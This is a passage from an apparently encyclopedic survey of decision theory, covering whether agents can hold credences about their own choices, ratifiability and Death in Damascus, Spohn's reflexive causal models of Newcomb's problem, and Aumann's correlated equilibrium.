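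Rabinowicz replies that Levi has shown only that the agent will accept the combination of betting on A and doing A. Suppose the bet costs 10 and returns 10 if she does A. She loses nothing by taking the bet and doing A. But if she has any doubt that she will do A, she should not take the bet considered on its own, since she might lose 10 and cannot gain. Rabinowicz compares her to a motorist behind a slow vehicle who is willing to swerve and accelerate, but who would not accelerate if he doubted that he would swerve.

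Levi answers that offering the bet turns two options into four, and that each combination of a bet and an act is under the agent's control. She cannot choose "bet on A and do A" and then wonder whether she will do A. She could consider the bet on its own only if it were not up to her whether A or B happened. In that case her betting rate would reveal a credence, but she would not be deliberating about A and B.

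This is a good answer to the objection about combinations, but it does not solve the original problem with bets. If she controls the whole combination, her willingness to pay the full stake shows that she prefers A, and Levi agrees that it does not show how likely she thinks A is. To conclude that she is certain of A, we must suppose that her credences are her betting rates. Levi says that his argument has always depended on this supposition, which Rabinowicz rejects.

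In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) attacks other steps in Levi's argument. A rational agent need not be certain that she is rational, since her evidence about that is rarely conclusive. Even if she is certain that she will choose rationally, she may not yet know which option is rational, and she deliberates to find out. If Levi has in mind an ideal agent who sees the answer immediately, then her rationality, rather than her predicting the choice, leaves her nothing to deliberate about. Hájek also denies that being certain she won't do something makes her unable to do it. For example, someone who is sure she will order the red wine can still order the white.

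Hájek's example of tied options is less convincing. He says that if two wines are equally good and the agent leaves the choice to a fair coin, she ought to have a credence of 0.5 in choosing each. Vavova points out in *Deliberation and prediction* that this is not a case of deliberation.

### What act credences could be for

Spohn also has an argument that does not depend on bets. To decide what to do, an agent needs to know how much she likes each act, which depends on what she thinks would result from it and how much she would like those results. It does not depend on how likely she is to do it. When someone says "I'm very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter", Spohn takes him to mean that he is unlikely to find himself in a situation where shorts would be the best choice, such as an unusually warm day or an offer of 1,000 marks to wear them. The remark is out of place once he has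 to decide whether to wear shorts.

Joyce agrees that the probability of an act is no reason for or against doing it. But Rabinowicz suggests two ways act credences might still be useful. An agent with limited time can give less thought to an unattractive option that she is very unlikely to choose. Act credences can also explain why some decisions are unstable. In Death in Damascus, Death is waiting for the agent in one of two places and is good at predicting where she will go. As she inclines towards one place, she becomes more confident that she will go there, and so more confident that Death is there, which makes the other place look better. She then inclines towards the other place, and the same reasoning makes the first look better.

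Spohn told Rabinowicz that these suggestions treat decision theory as a theory of how people deliberate, which he regards as an entirely different subject. This is a fair reply to the point about saving time, but it works less well for Death in Damascus. CDT scores each city by the agent's credence that Death is in the other one, which depends on how likely she thinks she is to go to that other city. So in problems with a predictor, act credences can affect the scores themselves, not just how she arrives at them.

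Joyce himself keeps credences about one's own acts because they help to explain how a decision leads to an act. An agent who sees an act as under her control believes that she will do it if she decides to, and that she won't if she decides not to. If she also has credences about what she will decide, she must have credences about what she will do. Liu and Price note that the beliefs about control are conditional, and that several philosophers, including Ramsey and Hájek, think one can have a credence in something given a condition without having any credence in the condition itself. Joyce's case therefore depends on whether agents need credences about their own decisions. He thinks they do, because on his account part of making a decision is becoming certain of what one has decided.

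Game theorists have relied on act credences too. They often assume common knowledge that all the players are rational. If each player can also work out what rational players would do, she knows that she will not make certain moves, contrary to the weak form of the thesis. Rabinowicz thinks it is usually enough for each player to believe that the *others* are rational, and that they believe the same of everyone but themselves. He is less sure how to repair Robert Aumann's 1987 argument that rational players will reach a correlated equilibrium (roughly, a pattern of play in which everyone's moves may depend on shared signals). Aumann gives each player prior probabilities for every combination of moves, including her own. Levi takes the difficulty to show how much the thesis matters, but an opponent can take it as a reason to doubt the thesis.

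### Predicting oneself and being free

Aside from arguments about bets, many people find the thesis plausible because predicting an act means treating it as an event that will happen or not, while deliberating about it means treating it as up to oneself. Rabinowicz traces the idea to Kant, who held that one can regard the same action either as a natural event with causes or as free. Ramsey wrote in 1929 that a person considering an act is not trying to discover whether she will do it, since she can make it true or false that she will.

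Jennie Louise (2009) presents the idea as a conflict between assumptions. When I deliberate, I assume that I can act on my reasons, but when I predict what I will do, I seem to assume that I am an object moved by causes outside my control. Hájek objects that prediction doesn't require the second assumption. A friend can predict my choice by imagining himself in my place with my reasons, without denying that I am free. I can also predict what I will order next Tuesday while expecting to choose it freely.

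Huw Price has argued that, from her own point of view, a deliberating agent has no evidence about how she will choose. Hájek thinks she normally has more evidence than anyone else, because she remembers her past choices and may notice inclinations that nobody else can detect, such as a slight leaning towards red wine when she is choosing between red and white. Price has also said that the agent's special authority over her own acts overrides any prediction of them. Hájek replies that, if so, onlookers are the ones who should have no credences about her choice, because they lack this authority.

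Joyce holds that an agent's belief about her own decision is self-fulfilling. Her confidence that she will decide on A helps to bring that decision about, and so gives her evidence for it. As she deliberates and A comes to look better than the alternatives, her credence that she will decide on A rises, and she has decided when it reaches 1. This would be wishful thinking if the belief did not help to make itself true, as it would be if she lowered her credence in rain just because she would prefer a dry day. Joyce infers that the agent can ignore any earlier evidence about what she was likely to do.

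### Credences that come and go

The strong form of the thesis has an odd consequence, which Hájek and Rabinowicz both use against it. Someone may think on Monday that she is 50% likely to order red wine on Friday. According to the thesis, she loses that credence when she opens the menu on Friday and starts to deliberate, and she has a credence again once she orders. On the standard Bayesian view, people should change their credences only by conditionalizing, which means replacing them with their earlier credences given what they have learned. But she need not have learned anything relevant when she opened the menu. Rabinowicz asks why she should give up a credence when she still remembers her evidence for it.

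These gaps also spread to other beliefs. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, certain that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no credence that he will go to Iraq, he can't have one that she will worry. If he has a twin who faces the same choice and will choose the same way, he can't have a credence about what his twin will do either. And an agent who has studied the decisions of two people, and knows only that she is one of them, would have to give up her credences about both to be sure of obeying the thesis.

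Hájek adds that people compare the likelihood of their options all the time. A diner who is still choosing can judge that she is more likely to order red wine than to order red wine followed by port, and that both are more likely than a shot of petrol. If a candidate is deliberating at length between two job offers and a dean adds $10,000 to one of them, it is natural for her to think she is now more likely to accept it.

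Rabinowicz describes a milder version of the thesis that would reduce these problems. Perhaps a person keeps her prediction when she opens the menu but cannot use it in choosing, as if one part of her mind dealt with beliefs and another with choices. Supporters would still have to explain why a harmless credence should be kept from the part that chooses.

In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) argue that gaps are less strange than they look. (DARC is Hájek's abbreviation for the strong thesis, "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences".) They imagine Miss Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learned something relevant, and she is now thinking it over in the garden. Reporting that she is 75% confident would be misleading, and she has not yet reached a new figure. Anyone who takes time to update her beliefs will have such gaps. The comparison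 greatly weakens the objection, though the diner, unlike Miss Marple, may have no new evidence to think about.

### Looking through the question

Liu and Price think that the crowding-out thesis is partly right, and they explain why by appealing to what philosophers call transparency. A woman who is asked whether she believed yesterday that it would rain tries to remember her state of mind, but if she is asked whether she believes that it is raining now, she looks out of the window. She answers the question about her present belief by considering the weather. Liu and Price follow the philosopher Richard Moran, who distinguishes making up one's mind from finding out what one believes, as one might find out what another person believes.

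Moran applies the same distinction to action. Someone who asks herself "What am I going to do now?" normally answers by considering what would be best to do. Once she has decided, she knows what she will do because she decided, not because she collected evidence about herself.

Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner asks whether he will have toast this morning and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He answers the first question by deciding and the second by predicting. After a week of wrong predictions, she sarcastically asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it today. While he is still deciding, her second question amounts to the first. His phone might predict his order from his past breakfasts, but he is the one who takes responsibility for it.

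Liu and Price argue that much of the dispute is about words. Joyce counts a forming intention as a kind of belief, so on his view a deliberating agent has beliefs about what she will do. Ramsey treats intentions and beliefs as distinct, and says that she acquires the belief after she has formed the intention. Levi uses "prediction" to mean a credence based on ordinary evidence, but Joyce agrees that such evidence need not constrain her while she deliberates. Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Levi accept the same point about deliberation and describe it differently.

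Their diagnosis is persuasive about Joyce and Levi, but it doesn't fully establish the strong form of the thesis, that the agent *has* no act credences. Transparency concerns how she answers a question about what she will do. As Hájek notes, a person can have a credence without attending to it, so the diner might still have her estimate from Monday. Liu and Price allow that she could keep a record of it, and that one may call the record a credence if one likes. They claim only that it does not have its usual authority while she is deciding. This claim is much weaker than Spohn's and Levi's view, and Hájek could accept most of it without giving up his own.

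### When the evidence says one will fail

Vavova thinks Hájek's examples about wine and dinner are too easy. In a case she takes from Berislav Marušić, someone who has kept about 30% of her past resolutions to exercise is considering whether to run a marathon. Her evidence suggests that she has a 30% chance of keeping a resolution to run it. She seems to be ignoring that evidence if she believes she will succeed, but it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run if she believes she will probably give up. Vavova finds the same puzzle in more serious cases, such as that of a woman considering a career in philosophy who knows how few women stay in the profession.

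Vavova compares this runner with a second, who would certainly keep up her training but has only a 30% chance of getting a place through a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But Vavova argues that the runners should not think about their own chances in the same way, because keeping up the training is up to the first runner, while winning the lottery is not up to the second. If the first runner treats her own perseverance as a lottery, she is mistaken about what she controls, and the mistake may cause her to fail.

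So in Vavova's view deliberation "complicates" prediction, rather than crowding it out or welcoming it. The statistics still matter to the runner. Similarly, a smoker who ignores how often people fail to quit may try without support, at a stressful time, and make failure more likely. Vavova sketches two ways the evidence might count differently for the person deciding. The runner might accept that her chance of success is 30% but be more than 30% confident that she will succeed, although this violates the principle that credences should match known chances. Or she might treat her record as weaker evidence than the odds of a lottery. Neither idea requires a gap in her credences, but Vavova leaves the details open.

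Levi could accept most of Vavova's example. According to him, something is an option for an agent only if she is certain that she will do it if she chooses to. The runner can sign up or start training today, but she cannot run the marathon today just by choosing to. Her 30% credence is about many later choices, which Levi allows her to predict. Vavova raises a real problem about how to treat predictions of one's future self, but it is separate from the question of whether one can predict a choice one is making now.

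### What would follow for the states

If the strong form is true, an agent cannot give a credence to a state that specifies what she will do. She also cannot give one to a state that her act is evidence about, because that credence and the strength of the evidence would together determine her credence in the act. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, for example, if her credence that the forecast was one box is q, her credence in one-boxing must be (q − 0.01)/0.98, so she cannot have the first credence without the second.

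This is a problem for CDT, which weights each outcome by the credence of its state. In Newcomb's problem a CDT agent doesn't need q, because two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever q is. In Death in Damascus neither act is better in both states, so she needs a credence about where Death is waiting to calculate the expected utility of either. Joyce denies that anything in CDT forces agents to predict their own acts. But if the agent has a definite credence about where Death is, and definite views about how accurately Death predicts each choice, her credence about her own act follows by arithmetic.

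EDT may be better off, because it only needs the probabilities of outcomes given each act, and Rabinowicz suggests that an agent could have these without having act credences. Spohn thought EDT would have a problem, because the standard definition of conditional probability uses act credences. Jeffrey's original theory did not allow an agent to have the conditional probabilities without the act credences, but by 1996 he accepted that an agent's probabilities could have gaps.

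Levi rejects both Jeffrey's theory and CDT, so far as they conflict, and denies that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem. He says the usual story gives the probability of each choice given the forecast. The argument for one-boxing requires the probability of each forecast given the choice, which the agent can calculate only after assigning probabilities to the forecasts, and these determine her act credences. This objection depends on how the predictor is described. If we are told directly that the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, the agent doesn't need to assign probabilities to the forecasts first. If we are also told that 99% of the forecasts of each kind come true, she can solve for her act credence, which must be exactly 0.5.

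According to Levi, decision theory can still evaluate options by the probabilities of their consequences given each option. Savage's scheme is the special case in which the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. The thesis thus supports a probabilistic reading of the independence requirement for any state that needs a credence. But an agent can still use the forecast as a column in a dominance argument, which needs no credences, so the thesis alone does not determine whether she should take one box or two.

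The thesis also allows an agent's choice next week to be a state in her decision today, if what she does today is no evidence about it. As Levi points out, the same proposition can describe an act in one decision and a state in another. The rule against putting a present choice among the states does not depend on the thesis, because such a state would not be logically independent of the acts. So even if Hájek is right about act credences, Savage's table cannot include states that specify the agent's own act.

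## What happens when the agent's own choice is written into the states?

Savage's table cannot include a state that specifies the agent's act, but it can include one that specifies her decision, as long as she might not do what she decides. She might decide to take both boxes and then lose her nerve, or reach for the wrong one. Jeffrey used this difference between deciding and acting to let an agent take her own decision into account. Others have since treated the decision itself as a cause, or described states that specify what every player in a game does.

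### Deciding and acting

In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Jeffrey tried to make EDT take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He proposed that an agent should choose only ratifiable acts. An act is ratifiable if it looks at least as good as any other on the supposition that she has finally decided on it. So A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

V(A | decided on A) ≥ V(B | decided on A)

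Here V(B | decided on A) is the expected utility of doing B after deciding on A. It weights each outcome of B by the agent's credence in the state that leads to it, supposing that she has decided on A and then does B.

Suppose the predictor foresees decisions with 99% accuracy, and a last-minute slip in carrying out a decision would be no evidence about the forecast. If the agent has decided to take one box, her credence that the opaque box is full is 0.99 whatever she then does. If she has decided to take both, it is 0.01.

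| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Has decided on one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Has decided on both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more in each row. An agent who had decided on one box would still prefer to take both, so only two-boxing is ratifiable. EDT in its original form compares the top left cell with the bottom right, so it favours one box.

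The result depends on what the predictor foresees. If it foresees acts, including slips, an agent who decides to take one box but then takes both should expect the opaque box to be empty. One-boxing is then ratifiable, with an expected payoff of 990,000 against 11,000 for taking both, and two-boxing is not. Jeffrey's test gives the causal answer only if the decision provides all the evidence about the forecast and the act adds none.

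Huttegger gives a different account of why an agent who follows EDT would take both boxes. In his account, she learns what her own beliefs and desires are by deliberating, whereas Eells assumed that she already knew them.

### Death in Damascus

Some problems, such as Death in Damascus, have no ratifiable act. In Gibbard and Harper's 1978 version, the agent can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and Death chose his city weeks ago by predicting where she would be. Suppose escaping adds 10 to her utility and the journey subtracts 1.

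| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 9 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 0 |

Suppose also that Death's predictions are always right. If she has decided to go, Death is in Aleppo, and staying is better by 11. If she has decided to stay, Death is in Damascus, and going is better by 9. So neither act is ratifiable. Without the ratifiability test, EDT recommends staying. Staying is worth 0 given that she stays, while going is worth −1 given that she goes, because of the cost of the journey.

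For CDT, the scores depend on her act credences. Let p be her credence that she will go to Aleppo, which is also her credence that Death is there. Going scores 10(1 − p) − 1, or 9 − 10p, and staying scores 10p. Going is ahead by 7 to 2 if p is 0.2, but staying is ahead by 8 to 1 if p is 0.8. The scores are equal only when p is 0.45, where both are 4.5.

Skyrms describes deliberation as a process that moves such credences. The agent calculates the scores, becomes more confident that she will do whatever looks better, and calculates again with her new credences. In one of his rules, she first averages the scores, weighting them by her current act credences. An act's lead is the amount by which it beats this average, or zero if it does not. Her new credence in going is

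(k × p + lead of going) / (k + sum of all the leads)

where k measures her caution. At p = 0.2 the average is 3, so going has a lead of 4. If k is 10, her credence in going rises from 0.2 to 0.43, then to 0.44, and it settles at 0.45. A rash agent with a k of 1 jumps from 0.2 to 0.84, then to 0.11 and 0.87, and never settles.

A deliberational equilibrium is a point where deliberation no longer changes the credences. For Skyrms, an agent at 0.45 is undecided, which is different from having chosen to toss a weighted coin. He also applied the idea to games. If two players deliberate like this and each can work out the other's credences, their deliberation can settle only at a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only her own.

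Joyce argues that CDT agents ought to reach equilibrium before they act. The forum post *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* quotes his principle of Full Information, which allows an agent to act on her assessments only if they take account of all the freely available evidence about what her acts are likely to cause. Someone who starts at 0.2 and sees that going to Aleppo scores 7 has acquired such evidence, because she now has reason to think that she will go, and so that Death is there. She should not leave for Aleppo just because going scores 7. At 0.45 she has no more such evidence to consider, and Joyce lets her pick either city.

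This gives CDT a definite answer, but picking fits awkwardly with Joyce's view that an agent has decided on an act when her credence in it reaches 1. If she picks Aleppo and her credence in going rises to 1, staying looks better again, by 11, so she can carry out her choice only if she stops evaluating it.

Frank Arntzenius avoids this step by treating being 45% confident of one act and 55% confident of the other as itself a "mixed" decision. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many such cases the proposal relies on an incorrect calculation of expected utility, and tentatively prefers Joyce's version.

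### Objections to equilibrium

Schwarz complains that requiring ratifiable acts leaves decision theory silent when there are none. He would like a theory that could serve as instructions for building an ideal agent, which should cover as many cases as possible. He also doubts that shifting credences solve the problem. Suppose Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but his sister will kill the agent at once if the agent ends up unsure what to do. Settling on either city gives the agent a 40% chance of escape, so she should settle on one. Yet neither choice is ratifiable. With the payoffs above, if she has decided to stay, staying scores 4 and going scores 5. The example is effective against anyone who says that a rational agent must end in equilibrium, because in equilibrium she would be undecided and Death's sister would kill her.

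Andy Egan's cases from 2007 raise a different worry. In one, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without them but does not want to die, and she is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Suppose pressing is worth 10 if she is not a psychopath and −90 if she is, and not pressing is worth 0. Her credence that she is a psychopath is 0.95 given that she presses and 0.05 given that she doesn't. If she starts out sure she won't press, pressing scores 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, so pressing seems to be the right choice under CDT, which Egan considers absurd.

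Deliberation corrects the first calculation. As she inclines towards pressing, her credence that she is a psychopath rises. When she is about 6% confident that she will press, that credence reaches 0.1 and pressing scores 0, the same as not pressing. But if an agent in equilibrium may pick either act, she may still press the button, although anyone who does so has a 95% chance of dying. A theory that permits this will not satisfy those who share Egan's intuition that pressing is clearly irrational.

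Arif Ahmed adds a coin to Death in Damascus. For a small fee, a merchant will toss it and send the agent to Aleppo on heads or keep her in Damascus on tails. Death can foresee whether she will accept the offer but not how the coin will land. Let q be her credence that Death is in Aleppo. Going to Aleppo scores 9 − 10q and staying in Damascus scores 10q, so before the fee the toss scores their average, 4.5, whatever q is. One of the two cities always scores at least 4.5, so a CDT agent never pays the fee. Yet half of those who toss the coin escape Death, while people who choose for themselves almost always meet him.

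A defender of CDT can answer as two-boxers answer the argument from riches. Wherever Death was waiting, going to the other city would have saved the agent for certain, while the coin would have saved her only half the time. This reply is consistent, but it is less comfortable here than in Newcomb's problem, where the two-boxer knows which act is better given the forecast. The agent in Damascus knows only that one of the cities is safe and that she will almost certainly choose the other.

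*Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* argues that adding an intermediate step with no causal consequences changes what Joyce's version of CDT recommends. In *Intentions and instability*, Bales (2020) argues that Egan's objection to CDT fails if an agent's options are intentions, as many philosophers think, rather than the acts that carry them out. Treating intentions as options can also change the answer to Newcomb's problem, because an intention may have effects that the act does not.

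### A decision that causes its own prediction

Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision model must contain no act credences, and he was a convinced two-boxer for many years. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he argues that causal decision theorists should take one box. Two-boxers usually reply to the argument from riches that the predictor rewards irrationality, but Spohn says this reply has come to sound self-pitying to him.

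He uses diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. In an ordinary decision model, no arrow runs into an act, because the agent is about to set it herself. So anything the act does not cause is also probabilistically independent of it. In the usual diagram of Newcomb's problem, the act and the forecast each have an arrow to the winnings, but no arrow connects the act and the forecast, so two-boxing dominates.

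Spohn thinks this diagram leaves out the decision. He adds a node for it, which stands for the complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. The decision causes the act, but it can also have other effects. Spohn says his argument depends entirely on this possibility. It is easy to grant, since people read one another's intentions from faces and gestures before anyone has acted. He calls models with such nodes reflexive, because in them the agent reflects on the causes of her own acts.

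His clearest example is the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers the agent $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and she keeps the money whether or not she drinks. At noon she will have no reason to drink, and since she can foresee this, it seems she cannot form the intention tonight.

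Spohn replies that this is true only if she leaves the decision until noon. If she decides before midnight, her decision causes both the scanner's reading and what she does the next day. Deciding to drink brings her $10,000 and a few bad hours, while deciding not to brings her nothing, so she should decide to drink. At noon she empties the glass without reconsidering.

Newcomb's problem allows two diagrams of this kind. In Eells's diagram, an unknown earlier factor causes both the forecast and the decision, and an agent who knows her own decision should take both boxes. In Spohn's diagram, the decision causes both the act and the forecast. If the forecast matches the decision 99% of the time, deciding on one box is worth $990,000 and deciding on both is worth $11,000.

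These are the top left and bottom right cells of the table of decisions and acts. Jeffrey's test compares the acts with the decision held fixed, so it compares cells in the same row. Spohn varies the decision and lets the act follow from it. He regards this as CDT, because every arrow in his diagram is an ordinary causal one, and he still rejects purely evidential reasons, such as not smoking because smoking would be a sign of a bad gene.

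Spohn also explains how his diagram relates to the usual one. Removing the decision node leaves the act and the forecast correlated, with nothing in the diagram to explain the correlation, so an arrow has to join them. Arrows normally run from the earlier event to the later one, here from the forecast to the act. But a decision model deletes every arrow into an act, so the connection would be lost. If the decision's side effect had come after the act, the arrow would have run from the act and been kept. Spohn sees no reason why the timing of a side effect should matter, so he always draws the arrow from the act to the side effect. In Newcomb's problem, where the side effect is the forecast, the arrow points backwards in time. He calls it a "shadow arrow", a trace of the common cause (the decision), and denies that the act influences the past.

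The two diagrams also let him keep most of his old view about act credences. In the reflexive model, the agent has a credence in everything, including her own act. The reduced model includes no credence in the act she is choosing, but it contains everything she needs to choose it.

The shadow arrow is justified only if the arrow it replaces, from the decision to the forecast, is justified. A cause must come before its effect, so the agent must have decided before the predictor made the forecast. In the toxin puzzle she can, because she hears the offer before the scan. In Newcomb's problem she usually learns about the boxes only after the forecast. Spohn suggests that she was committed to one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, just as people have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever considering the question. He admits that this may be a weak point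 in his account but insists that it is the only one.

The comparison with beliefs makes it plausible that someone could have a standing disposition to take one box, and a predictor could certainly detect it. But this doesn't help someone who lacks the disposition. If she makes up her mind in front of the boxes, her decision comes after the forecast and cannot have caused it. The problem is hard to avoid under Spohn's own rules, because a reflexive model represents the agent at the time of the first decision in the model. A model in which the decision causes the forecast therefore represents her before the forecast, when she had never heard of the boxes.

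Spohn would answer that a person who is truly decided doesn't reconsider. If she contemplates a second decision about the same act, she admits that, from her own point of view, the first was not a real decision. This explains why a committed one-boxer leaves the extra $1,000 behind. But it doesn't give someone who is still undecided a reason to take one box, and the argument for two-boxing is meant for people who are undecided.

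The same difficulty appears in Spohn's variant of the smoking case, in which the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking. He says a rational person would not have the desire and therefore would not smoke. But someone who already has the desire gains nothing by abstaining, since smoking itself doesn't harm her.

The arrow is legitimate if the predictor reads a decision that the agent has already made. This would happen in a version of Newcomb's problem where she hears the rules, makes up her mind and then has her brain scanned. Two-boxers can agree that in this version she should commit to taking one box if she can. In the usual version, the arrow is legitimate only if an unconsidered disposition counts as a decision, and Spohn has not shown that it does.

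### States that fix every player's act

In a game, players are uncertain about one another's acts, so a full description of the possibilities has to include everyone's acts. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) uses a model in which each state specifies, among other things, what every player does. All the players have the same prior probabilities for the states. Each player privately learns that the true state is in a certain set. She always knows her own act but usually not the acts of others. She is Bayes rational if, given her information, no other act would have a higher expected payoff.

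Aumann's theorem is that if every player is Bayes rational in every state, their acts form a correlated equilibrium. One example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can yield or dare. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Dare | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a referee picks one of the three cells other than mutual daring, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver only her own part. A driver told to dare knows that the other was told to yield, so daring gives her 7 and yielding would give her 6. A driver told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to have been told to yield or to dare, so yielding gives her (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and daring would give her (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Neither driver can gain by disobeying if the other obeys, so the referee's scheme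 is a correlated equilibrium.

Each driver gets 5 on average. In two of the game's Nash equilibria, one driver dares and the other yields, for payoffs of 7 and 2. In the third, each yields with probability 2/3 independently of the other, and both get 4⅔. No mixture of these equilibria gives both drivers 5, because the two payoffs total at most 9⅓ in any of them. By coordinating, the drivers avoid the crash that happens one time in nine in the third equilibrium.

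Aumann's players need no referee, because their private information serves the same purpose. In his proof, a player considers a plan to change her act, such as "whenever I would yield, dare instead". She knows her own act, so she can evaluate the plan separately for each piece of information she might have. Since she is Bayes rational, the plan gains her nothing in any of these cases, and therefore nothing on average, which is the condition that defines a correlated equilibrium. Aumann also proves the converse, that rational players with suitable information could produce any correlated equilibrium.

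For two players, he writes the equilibrium condition as a set of inequalities. If the row player does j with positive probability, then for every alternative act i,

P(j, k₁) × [u(j, k₁) − u(i, k₁)] + P(j, k₂) × [u(j, k₂) − u(i, k₂)] + … ≥ 0

where k₁, k₂ and so on are the column player's acts and P(j, k₁) is the probability that the players do j and k₁. For yielding in Chicken, the sum is 1/3 × (6 − 7) + 1/3 × (2 − 0) = 1/3, so the condition holds.

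Dividing each weight by the probability of j gives the probability of the other player's act given j. The condition then requires j to do at least as well in expectation as every alternative, by the credences the player has on the supposition that she has chosen j. This has the form of Jeffrey's ratifiability test, in which the supposition fixes the weights used to evaluate both the act and its alternatives. Aumann does not mention ratifiability, but his correlated equilibria are the patterns of play in which every act a player might perform passes this test.

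Aumann writes each player's act into the state, even though she is free to choose it, because his model takes the point of view of an outside observer who doesn't know what the players will do. A player must consider this point of view too, because the others don't know what she will do. He says she learns about the others from the information that led to her choice, not from the choice itself. In Chicken, for example, she infers what the other driver is likely to do from the referee's instruction.

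The timing supports his answer. Pacuit and Roy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* distinguishes three stages: before anyone has decided, after the players have decided but before they know one another's choices, and after all the choices are public. Most of the research it surveys concerns the middle stage. A player who knows her own act at that stage is no longer deliberating about it, so even someone who thinks that people cannot predict their own acts while deliberating can accept that she knows it. As Rabinowicz pointed out, the shared priors still give her a probability for her own act, and it is less clear at which stage she is supposed to have that probability.

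The theorem also requires the players to have the same priors. Aumann argues that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption controversial. Without it, the players still reach what Aumann calls a subjective correlated equilibrium, but this rules out very little. Aumann gives a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, yet each expects to win 3 on average. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, disputes Aumann's claim that Bayesian rationality inevitably leads to correlated equilibrium.

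### Identical players

Aumann's players evaluate an alternative act by changing their own part of the state and keeping everyone else's fixed. This causes a problem if two players are bound to act alike. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. In Fourny (2017), each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting is better by 1 whatever the other player does.

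If the players are rational and identical, play only once, and know all this, they will do the same thing. They can then only get 2 each or 1 each, so it seems that both should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrational. As Fourny describes it, the players assume that there is exactly one rational strategy, infer from the symmetry of the game that they will both use it, and pick the strategy that is best when both use it.

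The symmetry shows that rational players will act alike, but not that they will cooperate. If defecting is the one rational strategy, both will defect, which is just as symmetrical. The argument for cooperation must also assume that each player may choose between the two symmetrical results as if she controlled both acts. A causal decision theorist rejects this assumption for the same reason she rejects one-boxing, with the other player in the predictor's place.

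Gilboa (1993), in *Can Free Choice Be Known?*, leaves the merits of the argument open but thinks the example reveals a possible inconsistency in the standard ways of modelling knowledge and decision. Aumann's model can be used to show where the problem arises. Since the players always act alike, the only states are one in which both cooperate and one in which both defect. A player knows her own act, so if she cooperates, she knows that the other player cooperates too. To judge whether cooperating was rational, she asks what she would have got by defecting while the other cooperated, which is 3. But she knows that the players always act alike, which rules that combination out. To consider it, she must suspend her belief that they are identical. Otherwise she has nothing to compare her act with, because she already knows that she cooperates.

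Gilboa concludes that a formal account of decision and rationality must avoid assuming that an agent knows her own choice. Like Levi, he means only the choice she is making now. Bonanno (2020) quotes his phrase for this, an "atom of decision", in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*.

Gaifman (1999) gives a similar warning in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*. He compares some puzzles about choice with the paradoxes that arise when sentences refer to themselves, and argues that rational choice must avoid this kind of circularity. Lewis's example of a predictor who promises a million for the irrational choice shows the danger, because whether the choice is irrational then depends on whether the agent believes it is.

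States can include the agent's acts and still satisfy Gilboa's restriction. Bonanno specifies the agent's act in every possible world but assumes that she always considers each of her acts possible. In his example, Bob is about to shower in an Italian hotel and wrongly believes that the right tap, marked "c", runs cold. He considers two worlds possible, one where he turns the left tap and gets hot water and one where he turns the right tap and gets cold. He therefore believes "if I turn the left tap, I will get hot water". Bonanno interprets this conditional as "either I don't turn the left tap or I get hot water", which is true in both worlds.

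The assumption is essential on this interpretation. If Bob were certain that he wouldn't turn the left tap, every statement beginning "if I turn the left tap" would come out true, including "if I turn the left tap, the hotel will flood", so he could not compare his options. An agent can therefore choose rationally without knowing in advance that she will do so, because she does not know her choice until she has made it.

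The restriction removes the inconsistency but does not settle whether cooperation is rational in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who considers only mutual cooperation and mutual defection possible believes she will get 2 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, so cooperating is rational by Bonanno's simplest definition. Under Aumann's condition, cooperation is irrational for the same two possibilities, because the condition holds the other player's act fixed.

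## Does an agent control the past and the laws of nature if they settle its choice?

A state can settle what an agent will do without mentioning her. Suppose determinism is true, meaning that the state of the world at any one time and the laws of nature together entail everything that happens later. A full description of the distant past and the laws then entails which act she will choose. This description should count as a state in CDT, because nothing she does now causally affects the past or the laws. But each state in a decision table must be consistent with every act available to her, and this one is consistent with only one.

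In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz explains that facts outside an agent's causal control can logically entail a fact within it. If the past and the laws entail that she raises her arm, she can't hold both of them fixed and still consider lowering it. This is harmless in most decisions, because nothing she cares about depends on the microscopic details of the remote past, but it causes problems in bets that Ahmed constructed.

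### A bet on the past

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed imagines that a woman named Suzie must choose between two bets on a proposition P:

| | P true | P false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

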